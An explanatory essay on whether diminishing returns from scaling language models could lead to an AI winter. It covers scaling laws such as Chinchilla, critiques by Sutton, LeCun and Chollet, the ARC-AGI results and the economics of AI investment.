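# Could diminishing returns from scaling language models bring an AI winter?

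## What is the argument, and what would count as an AI winter?

An AI winter is a lasting collapse of funding for artificial intelligence, and of interest in it, after the technology has disappointed the people paying for it. Researchers were already using the phrase in 1984, when the computer scientist Drew McDermott opened a conference panel with a "worst case scenario". In his scenario, government programmes collapse, every startup fails, large companies lose interest, and researchers rename their projects because nobody will fund anything connected with AI (McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues, *The Dark Ages of AI*, 1985). McDermott thought this unlikely, but a winter began within about five years. Senator (2026), in *Implications for AI Research*, counts two winters so far, one from the mid-1970s to 1980 and one from the late 1980s to the mid-1990s.

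The field is now in a far larger boom, which rests mainly on large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Some critics expect this boom to end in a third winter because they think the method developers use to build these models is nearing its limits.

### How developers build a language model

A language model is a large mathematical function that takes in text and gives a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. For example, after "She poured the tea into a", a model might give 50% to "cup", 20% to "mug" and 10% to "pot", and spread the rest over thousands of other tokens. During training, a computer compares these probabilities with the actual next token, here "cup", and adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers inside the function, to make "cup" slightly more likely in that spot. This training task is called next-token prediction.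 To produce new text, the software picks one token at random according to the model's probabilities, adds it to the end of the text and runs the model again.

Pretraining, the first and broadest stage of training, teaches a model to predict the next token in a very large body of text and code. The model can learn more than word order this way. According to *The Era of Predictive AI Is Almost Over* in The New Atlantis, the OpenAI researcher Alec Radford trained a model in 2017 to predict the next character in 82 million Amazon reviews. The model also became excellent at detecting the reviewer's mood, since an angry review continues differently from a happy one. Results like this encouraged companies to spend heavily on larger models and more data, hoping that better prediction would bring more abilities nobody had designed.

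Post-training is all the training a model gets after pretraining. Developers may fine-tune the model on example answers, and may also use reinforcement learning, in which the model produces an answer, something scores it, and training makes high-scoring answers more probable. For the original ChatGPT, testers compared pairs of answers, a separate network learned to predict their preferences, and OpenAI adjusted the model to raise the predicted score. Newer models also go through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which uses problems whose answers a computer can check, such as programming tasks and mathematical proofs. The Transformer article *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* attributes much of the recent progress in reasoning, coding and computer use to this kind of training.

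### Loss and compute

Developers score prediction with a number that goes by several names: loss, cross-entropy loss or log-perplexity. It is the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next. For a test text of N tokens, where the model gave the true tokens the probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on:

log-perplexity = −(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N)

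Suppose a model gives "into" a probability of 0.5, "a" 0.4 and "cup" 0.5. The negative logarithms are 0.69, 0.92 and 0.69, and their average is 0.77. Perplexity is e raised to that power, here about 2.15, so the model is on average about as uncertain as if it were choosing between slightly more than two equally likely tokens. A lower average is better, and a model that gave the same tokens 0.6, 0.5 and 0.6 would average 0.57. An average of zero would require certainty about every token, which is not possible in ordinary text because more than one word could often come next, such as "mug" instead of "cup".

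Loss figures are comparable only when they come from the same test text, which developers keep out of the training data. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, reports that its models' loss fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to below 0.8 for recent models. He acknowledges that other companies test on different data and that nobody knows how low the loss can go.

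Compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train or run a model. For years each main GPT release used roughly a hundred times as much as the last. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, GPT-5 would have needed about 10²⁷ operations of pretraining to continue that pattern, as many as an ordinary laptop would perform in 30 million years. OpenAI used far fewer. Companies justified increasing compute with scaling laws, which are formulas fitted to how loss falls as model size, data and compute grow. They also use compute to run finished models, which can write out intermediate steps before answering. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, report particularly large gains from this inference compute on complex problems in mathematics, software engineering and science.

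### The argument, step by step

The argument also relies on the concept of an agent, a system that takes an action, observes what happens and chooses its next action accordingly. Developers turn a language model into an agent by connecting it to tools such as a web browser or a command line, so that its output can open pages and run programs. An explicit goal is an outcome in the world that people train or build a system to bring about, rather than text they train it to predict. A chess program trained to win has an explicit goal. Human-level agency is the ability to pursue open-ended goals over weeks or months, learning along the way, about as well as a capable person.

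With those terms the case for a coming winter runs as follows.

1. Developers train language models to predict text, not to reach goals. Nothing that a model outputs in pretraining has any effect on what comes next, and most of what it knows dates from that stage.
2. Returns to scale diminish. Each further gain in prediction costs more data and compute than the one before.
3. Data, compute or money will run short. People have written only so much text, data centres take years to build, and investors eventually want profits.
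4. No other method will fill the gap. Reinforcement learning works best where a computer can check the answer, and much of human work offers no such check.
5. So progress stalls.
6. So funding collapses, because investors paid for continued improvement.
7. So human-level agents are far off.

Sparks (2024) made most of this argument in *Growing Signs of AI Development Slowdown*, a short text that followed press reports that Orion, OpenAI's planned successor to GPT-4, did not reliably beat GPT-4 on certain tasks. The text also describes a loop linking progress to money, in which hype attracts investment, investment pays for advances, and advances produce more hype. When the technology reaches its limits, the loop reverses, and pessimism cuts funding, which slows research, which deepens the pessimism. If that is right, a modest technical disappointment could grow into a collapse.

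The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus makes a version of the argument that is harder to refute because it does not depend on progress stopping. In *The great Generative AI unraveling*, Marcus (2026) grants that models may be improving but suggests they may not be improving fast enough to justify the trillions that companies are investing in them. On this view, a winter requires only that revenue grow more slowly than spending. Marcus has made the financial argument since August 2023 and admits that high valuations lasted much longer than he expected.

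Each step can fail while the others hold. Language models may lack goals after pretraining but acquire them, in every sense that matters for useful work, in post-training. Returns may diminish in loss without diminishing in ability. Pachocki predicts that as loss nears its floor, small gains in perplexity will correspond to larger leaps in intelligence, though his company has a stake in that forecast. Text may run short while data from practice problems does not. The fourth step matters most, because if another method fills the gap, abilities will still improve despite diminishing returns and scarce text. In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues found that gains were coming increasingly from post-training, and that more pretraining compute was still improving models.

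The last step does not depend on the middle ones. A person can believe that human-level agents require a different design without expecting today's systems to stall or investment to fall.

### Who holds which part

Few sceptics accept all seven steps. Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, defends the first in Patel's interview *Richard Sutton*, saying that predicting tokens is "not a goal" because it "doesn't change the world". Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, thinks that scaling language models will not by itself lead to human-level AI, and favours systems that learn to predict changes in the world using representations more abstract than words or pixels. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, says that an age of scaling lasted from 2020 to 2025 and has given way to a new age of research. David Silver, who led reinforcement learning at Google DeepMind, is betting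 on systems that learn from experience without copying human data. Yuan Cao, formerly a scientist there, compares a language model to a net that still has small holes however tightly one weaves it.

None of these five positions is a prediction of an AI winter. Transformer reports that LeCun's and Silver's new companies each raised more than $1 billion without a product to sell. Investors who doubted language models, or wanted a hedge against them, moved money within AI rather than out of it.

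Pachocki is among the firmest opponents of the claim of a stall. He expects better prediction to keep producing new abilities and thinks AI could help bring an "avalanche" of advances in pretraining as soon as 2027. The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz reads OpenAI's figures as further evidence that progress is accelerating. Demis Hassabis, who runs DeepMind, takes a middle position. He thinks existing techniques might be enough with some innovation, and puts the chance that one or two big ideas are still missing at roughly 50%. Bengio and colleagues think progress up to 2030 could plausibly slow, plateau, continue at its recent pace or accelerate dramatically.

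### Plateau, stall and winter

Much of the dispute comes from using one word, "slowdown", for three different events.

A plateau is a period in which one measure or one method stops improving much. Pretraining has plateaued if log-perplexity on the same held-out text stays nearly flat for two years or more while developers keep raising pretraining compute. Compute must rise because flat scores from runs of similar size don't show how much larger runs would improve. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) finds little change in OpenAI's pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, and renewed gains from GPT-5.3 onwards. It argues that the company's progress in between came almost entirely from post-training and the shift to reasoning models. Log-perplexity doesn't measure that progress because, as Pachocki notes, step-by-step reasoning drastically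 raises ability without changing the score. If Mowshowitz is right, OpenAI went through a plateau without a stall.

A stall is a period of years in which the abilities of the best systems improve little by any method. It matches "Progress Stalls", one of four scenarios in the OECD paper *Exploring Possible AI Trajectories Through 2030* (2026). The Northlines' summary of the scenario says that progress in the most advanced systems "largely halts". Recognising a stall requires several measures across all the leading developers. One useful measure is the time horizon, which is the length of task a model can complete at a given success rate, counted in the time a skilled human would need. Bengio and colleagues put the time horizon for reliable work on some coding tasks at about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier. If time horizons and results on other tests of real work did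 not improve for two years across the industry, that would be a stall. A flat score on an old benchmark would not be enough, because models may have reached the top of its scale, as GPT-4 largely had on the tests researchers used to judge GPT-2 and GPT-3.

The signs of an AI winter are in funding and interest rather than in research results. Senator lists five: research funding dries up, proposals avoid the term "AI", industry stops investing, companies close their pilot projects, and articles appear explaining why the technology failed. The list includes no threshold, so people date past winters differently. Senator says the second winter ended in the mid-1990s, Sparks says it ended in the early 2010s, and Sutton, in Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, calls 2003 a winter.

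A workable threshold for an AI winter is a fall of more than half in total spending on AI by companies, investors and governments, lasting at least three years. The threshold uses total spending because funding for one area can fall sharply without a lasting fall across AI. In the database of 914 AI companies behind Huxiu's *我们研究了914家AI公司，重新理解了泡沫* (2026), an analysis in the Chinese business press, funding for enterprise AI and office automation fell by 86% in two years and funding for computer vision by 67%. Private investment in AI as a whole never stayed below half its former level for long. The private investment figures leave out government research grants, so they can't show whether universities went through a winter of their own.

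Falling share prices do not meet the test either, because they can fall before companies cut spending. In mid-November 2026 Marcus counted six-month losses of 29% for the chipmaker Nvidia, 35% for Oracle and 54% for CoreWeave, which rents out computing power for AI. But a few weeks earlier, according to The Business Times' *The AI frenzy gets a reality check*, Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta were still on course to raise their combined capital spending from roughly $700 billion in 2026 to nearly $1 trillion in 2027.

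A stall need not cause a winter. In the OECD's stalled scenario, businesses keep spreading and applying the systems they already have, and revenue from those uses could support investment, though less of it. Senator calls a boom that deflates slowly to a sustainable level "realism" and considers it the best case. A winter could also come without a stall. Cahn (2026), in *Hope Amidst the AI Carnage*, describes an AI market in steep decline at the end of November while AI abilities in chip design, hardware engineering and battery research jumped. Cahn invests in AI startups, which gives him early information and a reason for optimism, but he also describes how a downturn could bankrupt them. He says they spend almost all their money on computing and have few staff to dismiss, so they cannot get through a downturn by cutting payroll as software firms did in 2022, and must raise money on worse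 terms or go bankrupt.

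## Does a system trained to predict text lack goals, and does that limit it?

The argument for a coming AI winter starts with pretraining, so the fair way to test its first step is to look at a base model, which has only been pretrained. Companies rarely sell base models, but every chatbot starts as one, and some sceptics think later training cannot remove a base model's limits.

### What pretraining rewards

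Pretraining does not expose a language model to the results of its own output, because the text it predicts is already written. If the model gives the fifth token a low probability, the sixth token stays the same. In reinforcement learning, the system's own actions change what comes next. A chess program that loses its queen on move five must play move six without it, and training favours moves that lead to wins.

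Richard Sutton thinks this flaw is fundamental. In a conversation with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in September 2025, he adopted the computer scientist John McCarthy's definition of intelligence as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals. Others can define intelligence differently, but Sutton also argues that a system needs some sign of whether it did the right thing in order to learn during its ordinary life. A chess player gets that sign by winning or losing, but a language model gets none when it replies in a conversation, because without a goal nothing defines a right reply. Sutton calls this a lack of ground truth. He concludes that what a model absorbs from text cannot even serve as a first guess for later experience to correct, because a first guess has to be about something that can turn out true or false.

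Patel objected that pretraining does have a ground truth, the actual next token, and that training adjusts the model whenever it gave that token a low probability. Sutton answered that the next token is what the model should say, not what the world does in response. Both have a point. Pretraining has an exact standard of correctness, but that standard measures agreement with existing text and doesn't test the model's own choices against their consequences.

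That record makes the gap smaller than Sutton suggests. He says language models can predict what a person would say but not what will happen. But people often write down what they did and what happened next, in laboratory reports, repair guides and records of games. A model that predicts the end of an honest laboratory report is predicting the result of an experiment, even though somebody else chose the experiment. However, no record shows how a particular customer will react tomorrow to the model's own advice.

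The training task also does not determine what kind of system it produces. *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*, a blog post on Astral Codex Ten, cites predictive coding, a neuroscience theory that the brain organises itself by constantly predicting its next sensory input and adjusting when the prediction fails. If the theory is right, prediction can produce a mind with goals. However, the comparison favours Sutton in one respect, because much of what a brain predicts is the effect of its own actions, which a base model does not predict.

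### Predicting people who have goals

A system can have no goal in training and still produce goal-directed text, because the people who wrote its training text had goals. Andreas (2022) explains how in *Language Models as Agent Models*. A writer has beliefs and desires, forms an intention to communicate something, and chooses words to carry it out. The model is trained only on the words, but the writer's beliefs affect all of them, so a model that infers something about the writer from the opening of a text will predict the rest better.

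Andreas tested this on an invented encyclopedia in which each article had a single author. A-type authors believed one set of statements, B-type authors another, and O-type authors believed everything in both sets, contradictions included. He generated 10,000 articles of ten statements each, with no label for the author, and trained a small neural network to predict them. Of the articles the network then produced, 31% fitted an A-type author, 33% fitted a B-type author and 36% fitted only an O-type author. A simple classifier that took the network's internal state at the fifth token as input identified the author type with 98% accuracy. When Andreas started the network from the average internal state for A-type articles, 89% of its output was A-type. The network could therefore produce articles that fitted one author's consistent beliefs, even though it had no consistent view of its own.

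Models trained on real text show traces of the same thing. In the model Alec Radford trained on Amazon reviews, a single neuron's value showed whether a review was positive with 92% accuracy, and fixing that neuron at its highest or lowest value changed the mood of the reviews the model wrote. In another experiment Andreas describes, researchers edited a model's internal representation of a full beaker to represent an empty one, and the model then never produced an instruction to pour the beaker out.

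The nearest evidence about goals comes from testing a model on questions whose most common answer on the internet is wrong. With an ordinary prompt, the model answered truthfully about 38% of the time. This rose to 58% when the prompt attributed the answers to a "Professor Smith" who wanted to be truthful, and fell below 20% when the prompt was full of conspiracy theories. None of the prompts contained facts about the questions, so some of the false answers must have come from the kind of author the model was predicting rather than from missing knowledge. The model was still wrong 42% of the time with the Professor Smith prompt, and Andreas presents these results as narrow slices of belief and desire, far from a general capacity.

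Some writers on AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems act as people intend, generalise the idea by calling a base model a simulator. They compare it to the laws of physics, which govern both a burglar and a police officer but have no aims of their own. Similarly, one model can produce the speeches of a general and of the general's enemy, and pretraining does not train it to favour either side. Any agent in the text lasts only as long as the text includes it.

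A base model can lack an explicit goal and still act on one that somebody supplies. Given a command line and the prompt "find out why this program crashes", the model outputs the command that a competent programmer would probably type next. The command is run, and its result is added to the text for the model to continue. The prediction has then changed the world, so Sutton's remark that predicted tokens influence nothing is true of pretraining but not of this kind of use.

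The base model has no steady preference for success. If the text describes a mediocre chess player, the best prediction is a mediocre move, even if the network is capable of finding a better one. If someone asks for a cure for Alzheimer's disease, the best prediction resembles what people have already written about curing it. Post-training with rewards addresses this weakness by making successful outputs more probable than merely plausible ones. When Patel pointed out that language models had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, Sutton agreed that such systems can have the goal of finding a proof and are "in some way given that goal". But he replied that mathematics resembles planning with known rules, whereas a system has to learn the consequences of actions in the physical world by acting.

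### Is human ability a ceiling?

A common worry is that a system trained on human writing can at best equal the humans who wrote it. Silver and Sutton (2025) similarly argue in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* that imitation can reproduce many human abilities to a competent level but probably cannot achieve superhuman intelligence across many important subjects, because new theorems and scientific breakthroughs lie outside existing human data.

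The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky (2023), in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, replies that predicting a text can be much harder than writing it. Suppose a web page lists products of two primes, each followed by its factors. Whoever wrote the entry "8,633, 89, 97" only had to multiply 89 by 97, but a model that has read "8,633" has to factor it to predict what follows. For very large primes, nobody has a practical way to do that on an ordinary computer. Similarly, scientists write the results section of a paper after seeing the outcome of their experiment, while a model that has read only the methods section has to work out what the experiment will show. Writers also spend days on passages that the model must predict one token at a time, with a fixed amount of calculation for each. The training task therefore keeps rewarding improvement well past the ability of the people who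 wrote the text.

Commenters under the post accepted that conclusion more readily than the reasoning. One objection was that a task's difficulty says little about how well a particular system will do it. No language model factors enormous numbers on its own, no matter how much doing so would reduce its loss. The argument removes one reason to expect models to stop at human level, but it does not show that any actual model will surpass that level, or at what cost. A commenter who expects language models to be a dead end still thought the point valid.

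Silver and Sutton write that an AI trained on human thought from 5,000 years ago might have explained a physical problem by animism, the belief that spirits inhabit natural things, and one trained on text from 300 years ago might have used Newton's mechanics. People got past each of these by making hypotheses, running experiments and changing their principles to fit the results. Yudkowsky's argument suggests that a good enough predictor of ancient texts could find regularities that the ancients missed, if the texts recorded enough observations of floods, harvests and the night sky. But pretraining cannot add observations, so for anything the ancients never observed, better prediction would only make the model better at predicting what animists would write.

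### Does the model need a model of the world?

In the interview *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika 2026), Yann LeCun objects that a pure language model does not plan, because it produces one token after another without searching for the best answer. He contrasts this with what he calls a world model, a system that predicts the next state of the world from its present state and a possible action. A machine with a world model could plan in situations it had never met by trying out sequences of actions inside the model and choosing one that leads to a desired end state.

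LeCun does not think the remedy is to train on video the way developers train on text. A text predictor can assign a probability to every possible next token because the number of tokens is finite. Nobody knows how to compute a useful probability distribution over every possible next frame of a video, and most of the detail in a frame is unpredictable. LeCun's alternative is the joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. One network, the encoder, compresses its input into an abstract representation that leaves out unpredictable detail, and a second network predicts the next representation. Similarly, a physicist can calculate the pressure of a gas from its temperature and volume without following each molecule. The main technical difficulty is collapse, in which the encoder learns to give the same output for every input, so the predictions are perfectly accurate but useless because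 they carry no information about the input.

Experiments give mixed evidence on whether next-token training builds a world model by itself. Transformer describes a 2022 experiment in which researchers trained a small language model on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without showing it the board or the rules. The model developed an internal representation of the board and used it to play. In a later experiment, researchers trained models on driving directions in New York City until their turn-by-turn predictions were almost flawless, but the map the researchers recovered was full of nonsensical routes and physically impossible features. A model can thus predict very well without a coherent picture of what it predicts, and an incoherent map is most likely to cause trouble when something unusual happens, such as a street closure.

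LeCun's complaint about search is somewhat weaker now that developers have added search. He acknowledges that some systems generate many candidate answers and use a separate network to choose the best, which he calls a very primitive form of what he wants. He no longer counts these systems as pure language models. That definition is reasonable, but it limits his claim to a kind of system that the leading companies have stopped relying on. His objection holds up better for robots and other machines that must handle continuous physical detail. LeCun also has a stake in the answer, as executive chairman of AMI Labs, a company built on the alternative approach.

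### Do errors compound?

LeCun has made another argument in talks since 2023, and it applies even to pure text. A language model commits to each token before it produces the next. Suppose that every token has the same probability e of being a mistake that ruins the answer, that mistakes are independent of one another, and that nothing later can repair them. Then an answer n tokens long is right with probability

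(1 − e)ⁿ

With e = 0.01, half of all answers have failed by the 69th token, and only 0.66% are still right at 500 tokens, which is less than a page of text. A model with a tenth of that error rate gets 61% right at 500 tokens, but only 0.67% at 5,000. If the formula described real models, reducing the error rate would never be enough, because a long enough task would still almost certainly fail.

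The algebra is correct, but real errors are not independent. An average error rate of 1% could mean about five mistakes in every 500-token answer, or a hundred mistakes in one answer out of twenty and none in the rest, in which case 95% of answers are right. Real text lies somewhere in between. Most tokens are nearly certain given the earlier ones, and mistakes cluster at a few difficult choices, such as which method to use.

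The assumption that nothing repairs a mistake matters more. Suppose instead that a model goes off course with probability e at each token and, once off course, gets back on course with probability r. Over a long text, the probability of being on course then settles at

r / (e + r)

For e = 0.01 and r = 0.1 that is 91%, whether after 500 tokens or 50,000. Patel gave Sutton an everyday example of such recovery, in which a model writes out one approach to a mathematics problem, notes that it is wrong and starts again with another. This requires the earlier tokens to stay in view, so conditioning on everything it has already written, which LeCun criticises, also gives the model the chance to correct itself.

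Outside checks help further. LeCun points out that a computer can run a program or check a mathematical proof. A model that succeeds only 0.66% of the time would have a 96% chance of producing at least one correct answer in 500 independent attempts, and a reliable checker would find it. The real chance would be lower because attempts by the same model share many of the same mistakes, and 500 attempts use 500 times the compute. Some errors also can't be reversed, such as an agent deleting the only copy of a file or emailing the wrong person. LeCun's formula is still a fair warning for tasks with many such steps and no checker.

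### Memorised patterns and new problems

François Chollet, an AI researcher who designed a well-known series of puzzle tests, sees a different limit. In his textbook *Deep Learning with Python*, he describes a trained network as a curve fitted to data, which can store information and blend what it has stored. On his account, a language model collects millions of small text-processing programs during training, and a prompt retrieves one of them, so the model is "helpless" when a problem is unlike anything in its training data, however simple the problem is. As an example, he notes that when people asked an early ChatGPT whether ten kilos of steel or one kilo of feathers is heavier, it answered that they weigh the same, which is the right answer to the familiar riddle about one kilo of each.

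Individual mistakes like this prove little, since developers fix them and people fall for trick questions too. Chollet's better evidence comes from ARC-AGI, a test he published in 2019. In each puzzle, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule, and applies it to a new grid. Every puzzle has its own rule, so memorised answers should not help. Between GPT-2 in 2019 and GPT-4.5 in 2025, developers scaled up base models by a factor of roughly 50,000, and scores on the test rose from 0% to around 10%. Chollet says an ordinary reader would easily score above 95%. The low scores may partly reflect the format, since grids converted into lines of text may be awkward for a language model. Still, such a small rise is strong evidence that scaling up base models did not by itself produce the ability to work out unfamiliar rules.

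In December 2024 OpenAI tested o3, a model that works through many possible reasoning steps before answering. It scored 76% at about $200 per puzzle and 88% at more than $20,000 per puzzle. Chollet changed his view of what was possible and wrote that o3 showed signs of "genuine fluid intelligence", his term for reasoning about unfamiliar problems. He attributes the improvement to test-time adaptation, in which a system searches for a solution, or even adjusts its own parameters, while working on a puzzle. He also objected that using so much computing looked more like code-breaking than nimble human thought.

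His harder second version of the test did not stay difficult for long. In *ARC Prize 2025*, Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) report that the best of 1,455 teams in the 2025 competition scored 24% on that version's private puzzles. They describe the year's main advance as the refinement loop, in which software repeatedly revises its solution to one puzzle. By the launch of the third version, according to The Decoder, both earlier versions were effectively saturated, largely because of extra software that developers had built around the models.

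ARC-AGI-3 puts a system in an unfamiliar interactive environment, where it has to learn how things work by acting. Every leading model scored below 1% at launch. GPT-6 Astra has since used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of the levels, and about 52% fewer actions per level on average, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The organisers had expected this kind of efficiency to keep separating people from machines. In the test, software around the model preserved its reasoning between steps and condensed long histories so that earlier work remained usable.

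Astra's result shows that a system built on next-token prediction need not fail when it encounters something new. It does not disprove what Chollet says about base models, because Astra is far from a base model. The gain came from adding to the base model, and the fourth step of the winter argument depends on ruling out such gains.

### Learning from experience

The strongest remaining point is Sutton's, and it concerns learning on the job more than goals. He argues that the world is too large for anyone to teach a system in advance everything it will need, which he calls the big world hypothesis. A new employee, for example, becomes useful by learning what one client likes and how one company works. A language model's parameters normally stay fixed after training, so whatever it picks up in a conversation is held in its context, the text it receives as input, and is lost when that text is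 removed. Silver and Sutton instead want agents that learn from one continuous stream of experience over years, with rewards taken from the environment. A health assistant might learn from a user's resting heart rate and sleep, and a language tutor from exam results.

Their definition of learning is wider than Sutton's remarks to Patel suggest. According to a footnote in their paper, a reinforcement learning algorithm learns to achieve a goal by trial and error and may adapt by any means, including within the context. By that definition, a model that reads an error message and changes its approach is already learning from experience, as was Astra in the puzzle environments. Sutton told Patel that language models will not make any changes when something unexpected happens. The models' parameters do stay fixed, but their behaviour can change over the next few thousand tokens.

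The disagreement is then about how long the learning lasts. Notes, summaries and longer contexts might carry months of experience from one task to the next, or a system might need to change its parameters as it works, as Sutton expects. Sutton himself describes a problem with changing parameters this way. Training a neural network on something new often damages what it could do before, an effect known as catastrophic interference. He says that researchers have few automated methods for making networks generalise well, and that modern deep learning uses none of them. This is a weakness of today's language models, but equally of any agent that learns continually with the same kind of network.

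Sutton and Patel also disagree about whether text is a good place to start. Patel argues that pretraining lets a model get some answers right from the beginning, which matters because a system that never succeeds receives no reward to learn from. Sutton replies that methods that build in human knowledge do well at first and then fall behind general methods that can use more computing power, a pattern he described in his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*. AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, shogi and Go, learned without human games and surpassed AlphaGo, which had used them.

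The games differed from most work because a computer could simulate them perfectly and always determine the winner. Silver and Sutton concede that agents of that generation never moved from closed problems with exact rewards to open-ended ones, and that training on human text supplied the missing breadth. Their leading example, DeepMind's AlphaProof, combines human data with experience. AlphaProof, which reached medal standard at the Mathematical Olympiad, started from about 100,000 formal proofs written by mathematicians and then generated 100 million more by trial and error with a proof checker. Silver and Sutton also believe that today's technology, with the right algorithms, is already a strong enough foundation for agents that learn from experience. On that view, a base model is unfinished, and its limits give no reason to expect a stall as long as developers can find enough experience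 for it to learn from.

Outside mathematics and software, that experience can be slow and expensive to gather. Transformer notes that a learner driver in Florida needs 50 supervised hours, while the system behind Waymo's driverless taxis still makes inexplicable mistakes after more than 200 million real miles and billions of simulated ones. Silver and Sutton add that trials of a new drug take time, however good the AI that designed it.

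## Why do returns to scale diminish, and is the training data running out?

The second step in the argument for an AI winter, that each further gain in prediction takes more computing power and text than the one before, is correct. Researchers reported these diminishing returns in the same papers that persuaded companies to build ever larger models. The third step, that developers will run short of data, follows partly from the second, because the text runs out sooner if each gain requires more of it.

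### The first scaling laws

To find a scaling law, researchers train a series of models of increasing size on increasing amounts of text. They record each model's loss and fit a curve that they can extend to models nobody has built yet. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, did this with models of up to 1.5 billion parameters. They found that loss followed a power law, which means that multiplying the compute by a fixed number always multiplied the loss by another fixed number. When they chose the best model size for each amount of compute C, the loss L was

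L = (C₀ / C)^0.05

where C₀ is a constant that depends partly on how the developers split text into tokens. An exponent of 0.05 is very small. Ten times the compute lowers the loss by 11%, and halving the loss would take about a million times the compute.

On a graph where both axes rise in multiples of ten, this curve is a straight line and looks like steady progress. On ordinary axes, it drops steeply and then flattens. Kaplan and colleagues saw no departure from the straight line even in their largest models, but they wrote that performance "must flatten out eventually before reaching zero loss". Their formula had no term for a minimum loss, so it could not show where that would happen.

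They also concluded that developers should spend extra compute mostly on larger models. With ten times the compute, a developer doing this would build a model 5.5 times as large and train it on only 1.8 times as much text. Developers largely followed this advice. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion, but both were trained on about 300 billion tokens.

### The Chinchilla formula

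Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models at DeepMind and reached a different conclusion. They found that model size and training text should grow in equal proportion, so a developer with ten times the compute should use about 3.2 times the parameters and 3.2 times the tokens. They traced part of the disagreement to the learning rate, which sets how far each training step adjusts the parameters. Developers normally lower it towards the end of a run. Kaplan and colleagues had used the same schedule for runs of every length, which made larger models look like a better use of compute than more text.

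To test their advice, Hoffmann and colleagues trained a model called Chinchilla with the same compute as Gopher, but with a quarter of the parameters and more than four times the text. Chinchilla did better than Gopher, GPT-3 and a model of 530 billion parameters on a wide range of tests. Its formula for loss is

L = E + A/Nᵃ + B/Dᵇ

where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the irreducible loss, the part that even a perfect predictor could not avoid. The term A/Nᵃ is the loss that comes from the model being too small, and B/Dᵇ is the loss that comes from training on too little text. The numbers A, B, a and b come from fitting the curve to the experiments. Compute is about 6 × N × D, because each token costs roughly two operations per parameter to make a prediction and four more to work out how to adjust the parameters.

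The published constants were wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 245 of the training runs from the positions and colours of dots in a chart and fitted the formula again. DeepMind's fitting software had stopped too early, and the paper had rounded the exponent b from 0.2849 to 0.28, which inflated the text term by about 13% for a typical run. The original constants implied that a developer should use about 70 tokens per parameter, although Chinchilla itself used 20. The corrected constants agree with 20:

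L = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

For Chinchilla, N is 70 billion and D is 1.4 trillion. N^0.3478 is about 5,915, so the size term is 482.01 / 5,915 = 0.081. D^0.3658 is about 27,740, so the text term is 0.075. More scale could remove at most the sum of these terms, 0.157, from this model's loss, and the remaining 1.817 is the floor.

If a developer multiplies the compute by ten and splits the increase evenly, parameters and text each grow by a factor of the square root of ten. The size term then shrinks by 33% and the text term by 34%. Each further tenfold increase in compute shrinks them by the same percentages.

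| Compute (operations) | Parameters | Tokens | Removable loss | Total loss | Gain from the last tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.9 × 10²³ | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.157 | 1.974 | |
| 5.9 × 10²⁴ | 221 billion | 4.4 trillion | 0.104 | 1.921 | 0.053 |
| 5.9 × 10²⁵ | 700 billion | 14 trillion | 0.069 | 1.886 | 0.035 |
| 5.9 × 10²⁶ | 2.2 trillion | 44 trillion | 0.046 | 1.863 | 0.023 |

A tenfold increase always removes about a third of the removable loss, but a third of a shrinking amount is a shrinking gain. A thousand times the compute lowers the total loss by less than 6%. (These figures are not comparable with OpenAI's, which the company measures on its own internal code.)

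### Why this does not by itself predict a stall

Loss is an average over every token, and a few tokens can matter far more than the rest. Suppose a model writes a thousand-token solution to a mathematics problem, and one token, the choice of method, decides whether the solution works. If training raises the probability of the right choice from 1% to 50%, the average loss falls by ln(50) / 1000, or about 0.004. That is less than a tenth of the first gain in the table, yet the model has gone from almost always failing to succeeding half the time. The same fall could also come from slightly better guesses about commas, so it is not possible to tell from the loss alone which abilities will appear. OpenAI's Pachocki writes that it was not clear in advance which abilities would arrive at which loss, and that groundbreaking results in mathematics began with a model whose loss was about 0.76.

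Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, collected scores for about 7,000 versions of mostly open models. For each level of pretraining compute, they estimated the score that only the best 2% of models exceed after post-training. This upper limit follows an S-shaped curve when plotted against the logarithm of compute, rising slowly, then steeply, then flattening as models approach the maximum score. At 10²⁴ operations, a little more than Chinchilla used, the limit was 83% on a test of following instructions and 54% on a set of hard mathematics problems.

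On four of the six tests, including a broad test of knowledge, the curve fitted to earlier models also described models released months later. On the mathematics problems, the limit for a given amount of compute kept rising. Models that had only been pretrained were already close to the limit on the knowledge test but far below it in mathematics and instruction following. Diminishing returns to pretraining therefore matter most for what a model knows, and the sceptics have a good case there. For reasoning, post-training can raise scores a great deal without more pretraining compute.

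The floor E is also uncertain. Besiroglu and colleagues estimate it at 1.817 with a standard error of 0.03, about a fifth of the 0.157 of loss that Chinchilla had left above the floor. The original constants put the floor at 1.693, which would leave Chinchilla 0.227 above it.

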